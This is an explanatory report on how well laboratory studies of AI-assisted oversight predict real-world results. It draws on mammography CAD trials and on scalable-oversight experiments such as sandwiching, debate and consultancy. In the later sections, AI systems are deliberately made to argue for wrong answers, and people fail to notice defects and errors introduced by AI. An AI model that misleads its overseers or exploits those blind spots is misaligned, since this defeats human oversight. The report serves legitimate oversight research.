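# Whether laboratory studies of AI-assisted human oversight predict oversight in practice

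## What a laboratory study of assisted oversight measures

In assisted oversight, a person judges whether something contains a problem and sees an AI aid's output before or while judging. That person, the overseer, may be a radiologist reading X-ray images with software that marks suspicious regions, a programmer reviewing code with an automated critic, or a rater who decides which of two answers is true after reading AI-written arguments about them. Most of the evidence that such aids help comes from short controlled experiments, which do not always predict what happens when people use the aids in their jobs. In breast-cancer screening, for example, detection software looked useful in early studies but showed no measurable benefit in large studies of ordinary US practice.

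Suppose researchers find that an aid raises the catch rate, the share of real problems that people flag, by ten percentage points. A hospital, or a company that checks AI-written code, then buys the aid. The buyer may see the same ten-point rise over a year of use, but it cannot work out from that figure how many extra problems its staff will find or what finding them will cost.

### The basic measures

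The catch rate is called sensitivity in medicine. The false alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the overseer flags, or one minus what medical researchers call specificity. Prevalence is the share of all cases that contain the problem. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that contain the problem.

The invented counts below describe one overseer in a test and in a year's work. The test has 200 cases, 100 of which contain a problem, and the year's work has 10,000, with 50 problem cases. Alone, the overseer has a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The aid raises these to 90% and 12%. The columns for the year assume that the rates are exactly the same as in the test.

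| | Test, alone | Test, with aid | Year, alone | Year, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems flagged | 80 | 90 | 40 | 45 |
| Problems missed | 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Sound cases flagged | 10 | 12 | 995 | 1,194 |
| Sound cases passed | 90 | 88 | 8,955 | 8,756 |
| Share of flags that are right | 89% | 88% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

So a gain of ten points means five more problems found in the year, along with 199 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if the problems are cancers, but not if they are typing errors. The share of flags that are correct is also much lower at work than in the test, even though the overseer is equally skilled in both. With prevalence *p*, catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f*, that share is *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*), so when *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

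The same measures apply to checking AI output. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the assessments. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct outputs. If 1% of outputs were wrong and those rates held, only about 4% of flags would be right.

An overseer can raise the catch rate by flagging more readily, but this also produces more false alarms. To separate skill from readiness to flag, researchers ask people to rate their suspicion of each case, say from 0 to 100, and calculate both rates at every possible cut-off. Plotting the catch rate against the false alarm rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with a problem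 gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. An aid could raise the catch rate by ten points either by helping people tell the cases apart, which raises the curve, or only by making them flag more readily, which moves them along the same curve (a criterion shift).

### How a reader study works

The standard laboratory experiment in medical imaging is the reader study, in which several clinicians read the same set of images with and without an aid. Manufacturers run such studies when they ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell detection software. The FDA's guidance on how to run them is *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022).

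A laboratory study first needs cases for which the correct answer is known. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a mammography study with nine readers and images from 220 women, used pathology to confirm cancers and treated a normal two-year follow-up as proof that a woman had none. The FDA advises that the clinicians who determine the correct answers should not also be readers in the study.

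Studies also enrich their test sets, making problems far more common than in practice so that readers have fewer cases to review. If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, a set with 100 cancers would need about 20,000 cases without enrichment, and each reader would have to go through all of them twice. The FDA accepts enriched sets and "stress tests" that investigators load with difficult cases, but warns that enrichment "will likely alter reader performance" compared with clinical practice.

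The readers should resemble the clinicians who will use the aid, and they practise with it on cases that are not in the test. *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, which covered the United States and Japan, is a fairly typical recent example. Each reader interpreted half the cases with the AI system and half without, waited a month, and then read the same cases with the conditions swapped. For every patient, the reader gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and recommended a next step. The investigators told the readers that the set contained extra cancers, but not how many. Practice varies on this, and *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes keeping readers unaware of the prevalence as uncontroversial good design.

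The lung study used a cross-over design, for which the FDA recommends a gap of at least four weeks so that readers forget the images. The alternative is a sequential design, in which a reader judges a case alone, sees the aid's marks and immediately judges again. Making the two judgements close together removes a lot of noise. But the sequential design also gives the aided judgement extra time, and a reader who knows that help is coming may flag too little on the first pass. Either effect would exaggerate the aid's benefit.

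In the multi-reader multi-case method, every reader usually reads every case, and the statistical analysis treats both readers and cases as samples from larger populations. The FDA recommends including a summary of the ROC curve in the main analysis and reporting catch and false alarm rates alongside it. Those two rates should come from an explicit decision, such as whether to call the patient back, because the clinician would act on that decision.

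In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, Petrick, Chen and colleagues at the FDA (2023) describe studies of AI aids for reading medical images as controlled "laboratory" studies, in which readers often see the image and little else, without the patient's history or other tests. They explain that these choices are meant to isolate the effect of the aid, and that measuring the "absolute" performance of clinicians in the real world is a different task. This is a reasonable defence, because a study can misjudge how well radiologists do with and without the aid and still get the difference between the two about right. It leaves open whether that difference persists in practice.

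### The same steps in oversight experiments and uplift trials

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI systems that are better at the task than they are. Experiments on these methods follow much the same steps as reader studies, but use questions instead of images.

In these studies, the experimenters know the correct answers and recruit judges who don't. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote pairs of true and false statements about 100 subtopics within ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and recruited non-experts online as judges. Each judge chose the statement that seemed true and gave a confidence score. The judge then read a debate in which two AI systems argued for opposite statements, in three turns of at most 100 words each, and chose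 again. They compared debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer while the judge questions it.

The consultancy experiments that *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews also have a counterpart to enrichment, because the experimenters assign the AI system the wrong answer half the time, probably far more often than a capable system would choose it. Judges also have little exposure to the task. Those in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), who were recruited online too, completed an average of 6.6 consultancy tasks or 8.8 debate tasks.

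When judges answer both before and after a debate, as readers do in the sequential reader study, their second answer again benefits from extra time as well as from the arguments. A consultancy group with the same number of rounds partly controls for that. In radiology, the detection software is separate from the mammogram, but in many oversight experiments the system that supplies the help is also the one whose answer is in doubt. That difference is harder to address through study design than the extra time.

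In a human uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without access to AI. They choose a task that stands in for the ability they care about, decide how to score it, recruit participants, and randomly assign each one to work with or without AI. Participants normally belong to one group only, so differences between people add more noise than in a cross-over study, where each reader is tested both with and without AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies. All but one of the studies were randomised trials. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and the researchers mostly recruited whomever they could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. Biology and biological risk were the most common subject.

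The group without AI usually has ordinary internet access. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological safety evaluations, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that participants can open a commercial chatbot at home after hours. If the control group gets AI help, the trial will tend to understate what AI access adds.

According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), some organisations use "uplift" for any increase in human performance from AI access, and others use it for help to people who intend harm. The word also suggests improvement, although AI access may have no effect or a negative one. Uplift trials measure success at a task, which need not involve catching anybody's errors. They are relevant to oversight because, like oversight studies, they require an inference from what people did with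 an AI system in a test to what they would do with it outside.

### Three accuracies that are easy to confuse

The aid's own accuracy, which regulators call standalone performance, can be measured without an overseer by running the software on cases with known answers and counting how many it gets right. The assisted person has an accuracy in a test and an accuracy at work, on real cases with the usual distractions. "Real oversight quality" means the assisted person's accuracy at work, and neither of the other two figures can simply be substituted for it.

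*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people assisted by an AI system were, on average, less accurate than the system itself. The researchers gave 192 online participants four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They picked the questions so that the system's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, and participants knew that it was right most of the time but not always. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to the system, but they would have got 75% by accepting all of its answers. This score from blind acceptance is the deference baseline, and it depends on the set-up. For example, it is 50% where experimenters make the AI system argue for the wrong answer half the time.

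A person working with an aid does not simply perform as well as the two would separately, added together. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust an aid's output, or its lack of a warning, when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the standard definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, which covers both omission errors, where a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, and commission errors, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice.

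*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect software increased them by 86.6%. When the software gave no alert for a real error, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did without it. The net benefit of an aid therefore depends on how often and in what way it is wrong, and the experimenter sets both by choosing the cases.

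Accuracy at work is by far the least studied of the three. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies with mostly artificial checking tasks. Their interviews with 17 software developers suggest what such tasks leave out. The developers decided for themselves what to inspect and how closely, whereas in a laboratory the experimenter usually decides this in advance. Some developers also took passing test results as a guarantee that AI-written code was correct.

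The catch rate is also harder to measure at work than in a laboratory study, where the correct answers are known. An organisation can follow up the cases its overseers flagged, but unless somebody checks the cases they passed, it cannot count the misses or calculate the catch rate. The FDA lists a version of this problem as verification bias, and notes that a trial under real clinical conditions may need an impractically large number of patients when the disease is rare.

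Overseers' own reports are not a reliable measure of how well they are overseeing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants were often highly confident when they missed these defects.

Whether a test result holds at work is a question of external validity, which Paskov and colleagues define as the extent to which a causal effect found in one study holds for other people, contexts and outcomes. Random assignment does not ensure it. In assisted oversight, the ten points could be lost, or could grow, for four obvious reasons. Problems are usually much rarer at work than in a test, and people may judge differently when they seldom see one. The judges, the cases and the comparison in the study may not match those of the organisation that buys the aid. A judgement in a laboratory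 has no consequences for a patient or a product, and the overseer has no other work waiting. People may also come to rely on the aid more, or less, over months of use.

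## How computer-aided detection in mammography looked in trials and in practice

US radiologists have used computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious regions on mammograms, since the late 1990s, so there are both early tests and large studies of its use in ordinary clinics. The common account that CAD succeeded in the laboratory but failed in practice is roughly right about practice and less accurate about the laboratory.

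When a mammogram looks suspicious, the clinic recalls the woman for more tests. Since few women at screening have cancer, the share of women recalled is close to the false alarm rate.

### Approval, payment and the early evidence

The FDA approved the ImageChecker, a CAD system from R2 Technology, on 26 June 1998. In its announcement three days later, the FDA (1998) wrote that the device could reduce the number of women diagnosed late because of a missed abnormality. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* mentioned studies in which the number of cancers radiologists found rose from about 80 in 100 to almost 88. According to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*, an FDA medical officer told the agency's advisers that the device could mark 31 to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review.

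Much of the early evidence measured how the software performed alone on old mammograms from women who turned out to have cancer. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review, cites a retrospective study from 2000 in which radiologists had missed 21% of cancers and CAD could have cut those misses by 77%. That would lower the miss rate to about 5%, but only if radiologists acted on every correct mark, and in a clinic they don't know which marks are correct.

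*Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, a 2004 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, reported a similar result. Researchers had run CAD on mammograms taken at least a year before diagnosis, and it marked 71% of the cancers that radiologists had missed. The lead author, Stamatia Destounis, spoke only of a "potential" to find cancers earlier. Although the headline suggested otherwise, no woman in the study was diagnosed earlier because of the software.

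Clinics adopted CAD quickly once insurance paid for it. In 2001, radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. That year Congress extended Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to cover CAD, and in 2002 Medicare raised the payment. By 2008, radiologists used CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, found higher use in private offices (81% of screening mammograms) than in hospitals (70%).

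### Sequential reading in real clinics

The most encouraging figures for radiologists using CAD came from sequential reading, in which they judged each mammogram just before and just after seeing the software's marks. In 2001 Freer and Ulissey published a sequential-reading study of 12,860 women at a community breast centre in Texas. The radiologists found 19.5% more cancers after they looked at the marks than before. Recalls rose from 6.5% to 7.7% of women, and the share of detected cancers that were at an early stage rose from 73% to 78%. In Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*, Freer called CAD a "technologic leap".

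The 19.5% increase in cancers detected amounted to eight cancers. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* reports that the radiologists found 41 of the 49 cancers without help and the other eight with the computer's marks. About 154 more women were recalled, or 19 for each extra cancer, which most people would probably consider worthwhile. *Screening mammograms*, a 2006 study by Morton, Whaley and colleagues, used the same design on 21,349 mammograms. The number of cancers detected also rose by eight, from 105 to 113, a gain of 7.6%.

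In 2004, David Gur of the University of Pittsburgh and colleagues compared cancer detection with and without CAD in one academic practice, using 115,571 mammograms read by 24 radiologists. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without CAD and 3.55 with it, a gain of 1.7%. The recall rate stayed at 11.4%.

These two results conflict less than they appear to. The 95% confidence interval around Gur's 1.7% ran from a loss of 11% to a gain of 19%, just short of Freer's figure, which was based on eight cancers. The radiologists may also have differed. Without the aid, those in Gur's practice recalled 11.4% of women, compared with 6.5% in Texas, and radiologists who recall more women probably leave fewer cancers for an aid to find.

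Sequential reading also has biases. Robert Nishikawa, a medical physicist at the University of Chicago, described two in a conference talk that the radiology news site AuntMinnie covered in *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011). Radiologists who expect help from CAD may take only a cursory first look. If the Texas radiologists would have found 45 of the 49 cancers without CAD at all, then half of the measured gain came from a hurried first reading. Radiologists may also do the opposite and look harder than usual the first time in a study they intend to publish, because they don't want colleagues to see how many cancers the software found for them. Nishikawa thought that the literature did not show which bias was at work.

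Nishikawa pointed to a remedy used by Fiona Gilbert and colleagues. The software gave no output in a small fraction of their cases, and the radiologists knew this would happen, so they could not count on its help. This probably removes the incentive for a careless first reading. It might also make radiologists more careful than they are at work, but Nishikawa preferred a study that slightly understates the software's benefit to one that overstates it.

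Sequential reading has another problem, which more careful first readings would not fix. *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* notes that the FDA requires radiologists to read the mammogram before they see the CAD marks, and forbids them to drop a finding because the software didn't mark it. If radiologists follow those rules, the second judgement can only add recalls to the first, so the study can show a benefit or no effect, but not that CAD made anyone miss a cancer. A radiologist who relies on the marks at work and stops searching carefully where there are none would do worse with CAD than without it, but a sequential study would still show a gain.

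### The field studies

Three large field studies came from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a network of US registries that links mammograms to later cancer diagnoses. Researchers can therefore count the cancers that radiologists missed, provided they were diagnosed within a year.

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis and colleagues published the earliest of these in 2007. The study covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities introduced CAD during that time, all using the ImageChecker. At those seven, recalls rose from 10.1% to 13.2% of mammograms, and biopsies rose by a fifth. The catch rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could easily have been chance. Fenton's group estimated that CAD led to about 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies for each additional cancer found, compared with 19 extra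 recalls per additional cancer in Texas.

Across all 43 facilities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it. The lower area suggests that radiologists using CAD were worse at distinguishing cancers from cancer-free cases, not just more likely to flag mammograms. However, the facilities that adopted CAD also differed from the others in other ways.

Critics objected to the study at once. According to Yee's *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, their main points were that radiologists had used CAD on only 7% of the mammograms and that different radiologists had read with and without it. The estimate of the catch rate with CAD was also imprecise, because only 156 women in that group had cancer. Its confidence interval ran from 77.3% to 89.4%, which includes the 88% from the time of approval. The 2007 study is good evidence that CAD brought more false alarms,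 but it could not rule out the benefit suggested by the early studies. Fenton's group acknowledged the problem and estimated that a study would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them with CAD, to measure the effect on the catch rate properly.

Their next study, in 2011, was much larger. According to NEJM Clinician, it covered 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres between 1998 and 2006, and 25 of those centres used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months. At those 25 centres, recalls rose from 8.4% to 8.9% and the catch rate did not change. The increase in recalls was much smaller than in the 2007 study.

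Constance Lehman and colleagues then studied 625,625 digital screening mammograms from 2003 to 2009. The mammograms had been read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities, with CAD used for about four-fifths of the images. Earlier studies had mostly covered film mammograms and the first years of CAD, so defenders of CAD could blame poor results on old equipment or inexperience. Lehman's group used only digital images, and their results did not change when they excluded each radiologist's first year with CAD.

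The table gives the figures without CAD first and with CAD second. For Fenton's studies, these figures come from the periods before and after centres introduced CAD.

| | Fenton, 2007 | Fenton, 2011 | Lehman, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women with cancer in the CAD group | 156 | 1,013 | 2,520 |
| Catch rate | 80.4%, 84.0% | no change | 87.3%, 85.3% |
| False alarm rate | 9.8%, 12.8% | 8.1%, 8.6% | 8.6%, 8.4% |
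| Recall rate | 10.1%, 13.2% | 8.4%, 8.9% | 9.1%, 8.7% |

Lehman's study included enough cancers to estimate how large any benefit could be. After adjustment for the women's age, the time since their last mammogram and some other differences, the odds of catching a cancer with CAD were 0.81 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.10). Even the top of that interval would raise a catch rate of 87.3% only to about 88.3%. So unless the comparison was badly skewed against CAD, the gain was no more than about one percentage point, compared with almost eight in the studies from 1998.

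The most worrying result in the study comes from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. They caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.53. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill, so this result is often quoted as evidence that CAD did harm. But the confidence interval ran from 0.29 to 0.97, and the group read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000, those mammograms would include about 230 cancers, and a six-point difference in detection would amount to about 15 women. Lehman's group advised caution about the result.

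The main limit on all three studies is that the researchers could not assign mammograms to CAD at random. Radiologists might have used it more often on difficult images. The 107 radiologists mostly worked with CAD at some sites and without it at others, and the sites may have had different patients. In Lehman's data, 73% of the women in the CAD group had had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% of the others. Recently screened women tend to have cancers that are harder to see, because the earlier screening has already found the obvious ones. In Fenton's 2007 data, mammography caught 77% of cancers in women screened 9 to 15 months earlier and 88% in those with longer gaps of about two years. Lehman's group adjusted for the time since the last mammogram, but they could not adjust for what they hadn't recorded, and breast density was missing for 40% of the mammograms without CAD.

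Some field evidence favours CAD. Yee reports that in 2008 Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, reviewed 231,221 mammograms and found a higher catch rate with CAD, with a small rise in recalls. A European trial led by Gilbert was randomised, but it compared one reader with CAD against two readers without it. British screening needed that comparison, but it did not show what an American clinic with one reader per mammogram would gain by buying CAD.

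### Nishikawa's objection to counting cancers

Nishikawa thought that many of the negative studies had measured the wrong thing. According to AuntMinnie, he argued that comparing the number of cancers a clinic finds before and after it introduces CAD can show almost no change even when CAD works very well.

In a hypothetical population with 100 new cancers a year, radiologists without CAD miss 20% of the new cancers and find them at the next screening, a year later. Each year there are therefore 120 cancers to find, 100 new and 20 missed the year before. The radiologists find 80 of the new ones and all 20 of the older ones, for a total of 100. CAD then halves the miss rate to 10%.

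| Year | New cancers | Left from last year | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year without CAD | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| First year with CAD | 100 | 20 | 110 | 10 |
| Second year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Third year with CAD | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |

Detections rise by ten for one year and then return to 100. Each year CAD still catches ten cancers that radiologists alone would have found a year later, but ten fewer missed cancers carry over from the year before. If *m* is the share of new cancers missed this year and *n* the share missed last year, the number found this year is 100(1 − *m*) + 100*n*. This equals 100 at any constant miss rate.

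A researcher who compared the three years before CAD was introduced with the three years after would count 300 cancers and then 310, a rise of 3.3%, even though CAD had halved the number of misses. The result doesn't depend much on Nishikawa's assumption that radiologists always find a missed cancer the second time. If they missed the leftover cancers as often as new ones, the temporary rise would be a little larger and would fade over several years, but annual detections would still settle at 100.

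The argument also helps with the puzzle of Freer and Gur. Sequential reading compares two judgements of the same woman on the same day, so both start from the same number of cancers. AuntMinnie's *Microcalcifications can’t escape CAD-enhanced mammography* adds that 27% of Freer's patients were having their baseline mammogram, so no earlier screening had removed cancers from that group. Nishikawa divided 11 of the largest studies by design. Studies that compared two periods found an average gain under 2%. For studies that compared two readings of the same mammogram, AuntMinnie gives 5.3% in one place and 9.3% in another. The higher figure is for a set of seven studies, in which recalls rose by 12.4%.

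Nishikawa concluded that researchers should leave before-and-after studies out of any pooled estimate and look instead at whether CAD finds cancers when they are smaller and at an earlier stage. He dismissed a 2008 review of ten studies, which had found more recalls with CAD and no clear increase in cancers detected, because it mixed before-and-after studies with studies of another design.

This is a strong objection to Gur's 2004 study, which counted detections and recalls but did not follow up missed cancers. It also applies to part of Lehman's study, although that study was not a before-and-after comparison. Lehman's group found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without CAD, as Nishikawa's model predicts for clinics that have used an aid that works for several years.

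But Lehman's group also counted interval cancers, which are found after a normal mammogram and before the next screening. Nishikawa's example has none, because in it every missed cancer is found at the next screening. In reality, some grow fast enough that the woman or her doctor notices them sooner. An aid that helped radiologists catch these would permanently lower the number of interval cancers. Lehman found 0.76 per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.62 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but CAD did worse on this measure, as it did on catch rate.

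Nishikawa could still object that these measures leave out some of CAD's benefit. Lehman's group followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screening, whichever came first. If a radiologist missed a slow-growing cancer and found it at the next screening, the first mammogram counted as a correct negative. Finding that cancer a year earlier would therefore barely change the measured catch rate. In Nishikawa's example, the catch rate measured this way would be 100% with or without CAD.

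The remaining measures are the size and stage of the cancers, which Nishikawa recommended using. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that in Fenton's 2011 study, CAD brought no improvement in the size or stage of invasive tumours or in whether they had reached the lymph nodes. This is the best answer to Nishikawa in the field data, but it is incomplete because 27.5 months with CAD covers only about two rounds of annual screening.

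The one sign of earlier detection was that Lehman found more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts, with CAD than without it (1.2 against 0.9 per 1,000 mammograms). Some of these would have become invasive cancers, and finding those early would help, but others would never have harmed anyone. If CAD mostly found the first kind, later screenings should eventually find fewer invasive cancers, but the studies did not run long enough to show whether they did. The extra diagnoses also led to more treatment. The ASCO Post reports an estimate that using CAD on every Medicare screening mammogram would send 1,118 more patients a year into treatment for the condition.

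### Did the laboratory studies overstate the benefit?

Lehman's group blamed the early optimism on laboratory studies, by which they meant counts of how often the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Those counts did mislead people, but they are different from reader studies, which had more mixed results.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) used a heavily enriched set of 120 cases. These included 31 earlier mammograms from women with interval cancers, which radiologists had originally passed as normal. Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without CAD. With CAD, the catch rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. All 19 radiologists recalled more cases with CAD.

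If those changes held in a population with 5 cancers per 1,000 women, the aid would find about half an extra cancer and cause 69 extra false alarms per 1,000 women screened, or roughly 140 false alarms per extra cancer. Fenton's estimate from practice four years later was 157. Some of that agreement must be luck, since the test contained only cancers that radiologists had already missed once, and the readers recalled far more women than they would at work. Still, anyone who had done this calculation in 2003 would have expected many extra recalls and very few extra cancers detected.

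In 2006 Stephen Taplin and colleagues reported from a large reader study that when the software failed to mark a visible lesion without calcium deposits, radiologists were less likely to call it abnormal. Sequential reading would miss this kind of harm.

In 2014, Elodia Cole and colleagues ran another reader study, testing CAD on digital mammograms from a large American imaging trial. They found no effect on radiologists' performance, and CAD's marks generally did not influence the radiologists. A smaller study by Jung, Kang and colleagues (2014), *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, used 20 readers and 100 sets of images, 30 of them with cancer, and found gains of about three percentage points in the share of cancers caught.

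The reader studies found gains ranging from zero to about ten points, and the large gains came with many more false alarms. These results predicted the field studies fairly well. The 20% figure that made CAD famous came from a working clinic, with real patients and a normal share of cancers. If that figure was inflated, the causes were the small number of cancers and the comparison between two readings minutes apart, and moving a study out of the laboratory does not correct for either.

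However, the laboratory studies did not predict the failure in time. Cole's study came out 16 years after approval, when most clinics already had the software, and the reader studies of 2003 and 2006 came after Medicare had started paying for it. With several studies to choose from, it is also easy to pick the ones that agreed with practice. Still, it seems fair to conclude that a reader study could give about the right answer when researchers looked at false alarms as well as detected cancers, and at what happened when the software gave no prompt.

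### Why CAD did not help

One explanation is that the software was too weak. In the 2003 reader study, it marked the cancer in only 16 of the 31 women who had one. It was also much better at finding calcium deposits than masses, which fits the rise in ductal carcinoma in situ without a matching rise in invasive cancers. Michael Linver, a radiologist quoted by Yee, argued that Fenton's data from 1998 to 2006 were out of date and that the average radiologist must benefit from newer CAD. Lehman's study, with digital images up to 2009, is evidence against that benefit. Much newer software did better in the Swedish randomised trial MASAI, but the trial also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram, so better software may not be the only reason.

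In Freer's study, the software marked 40 of the 49 lesions, nearly as many as the 41 that radiologists found unaided, and it marked the eight they had missed. Weak software is therefore not a sufficient explanation. The difficulty was in picking out the useful marks from all the others.

Radiologists in Freer's study rejected 97.4% of the marks. In the 2003 study, 82% of the women without cancer had at least one mark. Lehman's group considered the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises the detection rate by 20% and so finds one extra cancer per 1,000 women. Those 1,000 mammograms would carry 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist has to take the one useful mark seriously and dismiss thousands that look much like it. Following up too many marks leads to too many women being recalled, but a radiologist who gets used to dismissing marks will dismiss the useful one as well.

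Radiologists may have begun by following the marks and learned over the years to ignore them. Recall rates rose by three percentage points in Fenton's early data, by half a point in his later data and not at all in Lehman's. This explanation would also fit Cole's finding that marks had little influence. However, nobody tracked the same radiologists for long enough to confirm it, and the three studies differ in their clinics, periods and equipment. Fenton's group also checked whether the effect of CAD changed over time within their 2007 data and found no sign that it had.

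A third possibility is that radiologists looked less carefully because they had CAD. Taplin's reader study provides direct evidence for this, and the data on the 107 radiologists in Lehman's study provide weak evidence. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh told Yee that radiologists might be "getting complacent" about subtle masses, which the software marks poorly. Bonnie Rush, a breast imaging consultant, described radiologists who looked at the marks before the images, contrary to the FDA's rule. Neither gave figures for how often this happened. If complacency were common and severe, Lehman's main comparison would probably have shown a clearer drop in the catch rate than two percentage points, which could be chance. Harm from complacency may have cancelled out some real benefit from CAD, but the overall figures don't show the two effects separately.

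Payment helps explain why clinics bought CAD and kept using it. Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid over $20, and Lehman's group put the national cost at more than $400 million a year. Use grew rapidly after the payment rose, and the unfavorable studies of 2011 and 2015 had no visible effect on it. Radiology Business reports that 91.4% of digital mammography facilities used CAD in 2008, 90.2% in 2011 and 92.3% in 2016. This is good evidence that clinics did not need proof of benefit to buy or keep CAD. Payment doesn't directly explain why radiologists who had CAD found no more cancers, but it may have contributed, because a company whose customers get paid for each use has less reason to reduce false marks.

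According to AuntMinnie's *Study raises new doubts about value of breast CAD*, Fenton's commentary on Lehman's study calls on Congress to withdraw the Medicare payment for CAD. He argues that broad investment in a new technology should wait until large evaluations have shown that it works in the real world. Such an evaluation would have been hard to run before approval, since Fenton estimated in 2007 that it would need 375,000 mammograms in the CAD group alone. Researchers instead studied clinics after they had bought the software.

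## What experiments on AI-assisted oversight of AI have found

The mammography registries let researchers check early claims about CAD against years of ordinary screening. No comparable records exist yet for people who check the work of AI systems, and researchers have drawn more cautious conclusions from laboratory experiments since 2022. In the earliest experiment, people outperformed an AI system just by chatting with it. The gains shrank or disappeared when later researchers removed some of the advantages those people had.

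### Chatting with an unreliable model

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to study the oversight of very capable systems using existing models. Researchers pick tasks that specialists can do but that ordinary people and the model both fail at. Ordinary people then attempt the tasks with the model's help, and researchers check their answers against the specialists'. Researchers call this "sandwiching", after the model's place between the two groups of people.

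Bowman and colleagues tested AI-assisted oversight on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU tests factual knowledge across many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages, here under a time limit. Participants could chat with the model however they liked. On both sets, they did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. The researchers found this encouraging because they considered chatting a trivial baseline strategy.

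They thought that participants might have succeeded by cross-examining the model. For example, a participant could ask for specific facts before raising the question itself, or put each option as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation. Recchia and colleagues later reanalyzed the data, and their results fit poorly with this explanation. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Participants who sent more than one message were less likely to be right than those who sent one or none.

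Recchia and colleagues suggested that many participants had simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of the questions, and the model is right 65% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 79% right: the 40% the person knows, plus 65% of the remaining 60%. That is 14 percentage points better than the model alone, but the person never has to evaluate an answer on an unfamiliar subject, as oversight of more capable systems requires.

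In general, if *k* is the share of questions the person knows the answer to and *b* is the model's accuracy on those questions, the pair beats the model by *k*(1 − *b*). If *b* rises to 95% in the example, the gain falls from 14 percentage points to two. Current models answer far more factual questions correctly than those of 2022 did, so most of this kind of gain has probably disappeared.

The reanalysis is inconclusive. People probably talk for longer when a question is hard, and that alone would link long conversations to wrong answers. On QuALITY, the number of messages had no clear relation to accuracy, so the rule may not explain the gains there. Still, it seems clear that the 2022 result doesn't show how good people were at noticing the model's mistakes.

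### When people cannot rely on their own knowledge

Recchia and colleagues chose topics for their own experiments that few participants would know anything about. In the chat experiment, the 192 people helped by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, scored 71%, while the model alone scored 75%. Their instructions included the cross-examination techniques from 2022, and they spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. Half of them knew they could earn a £6 bonus for good questioning, but this made no clear difference.

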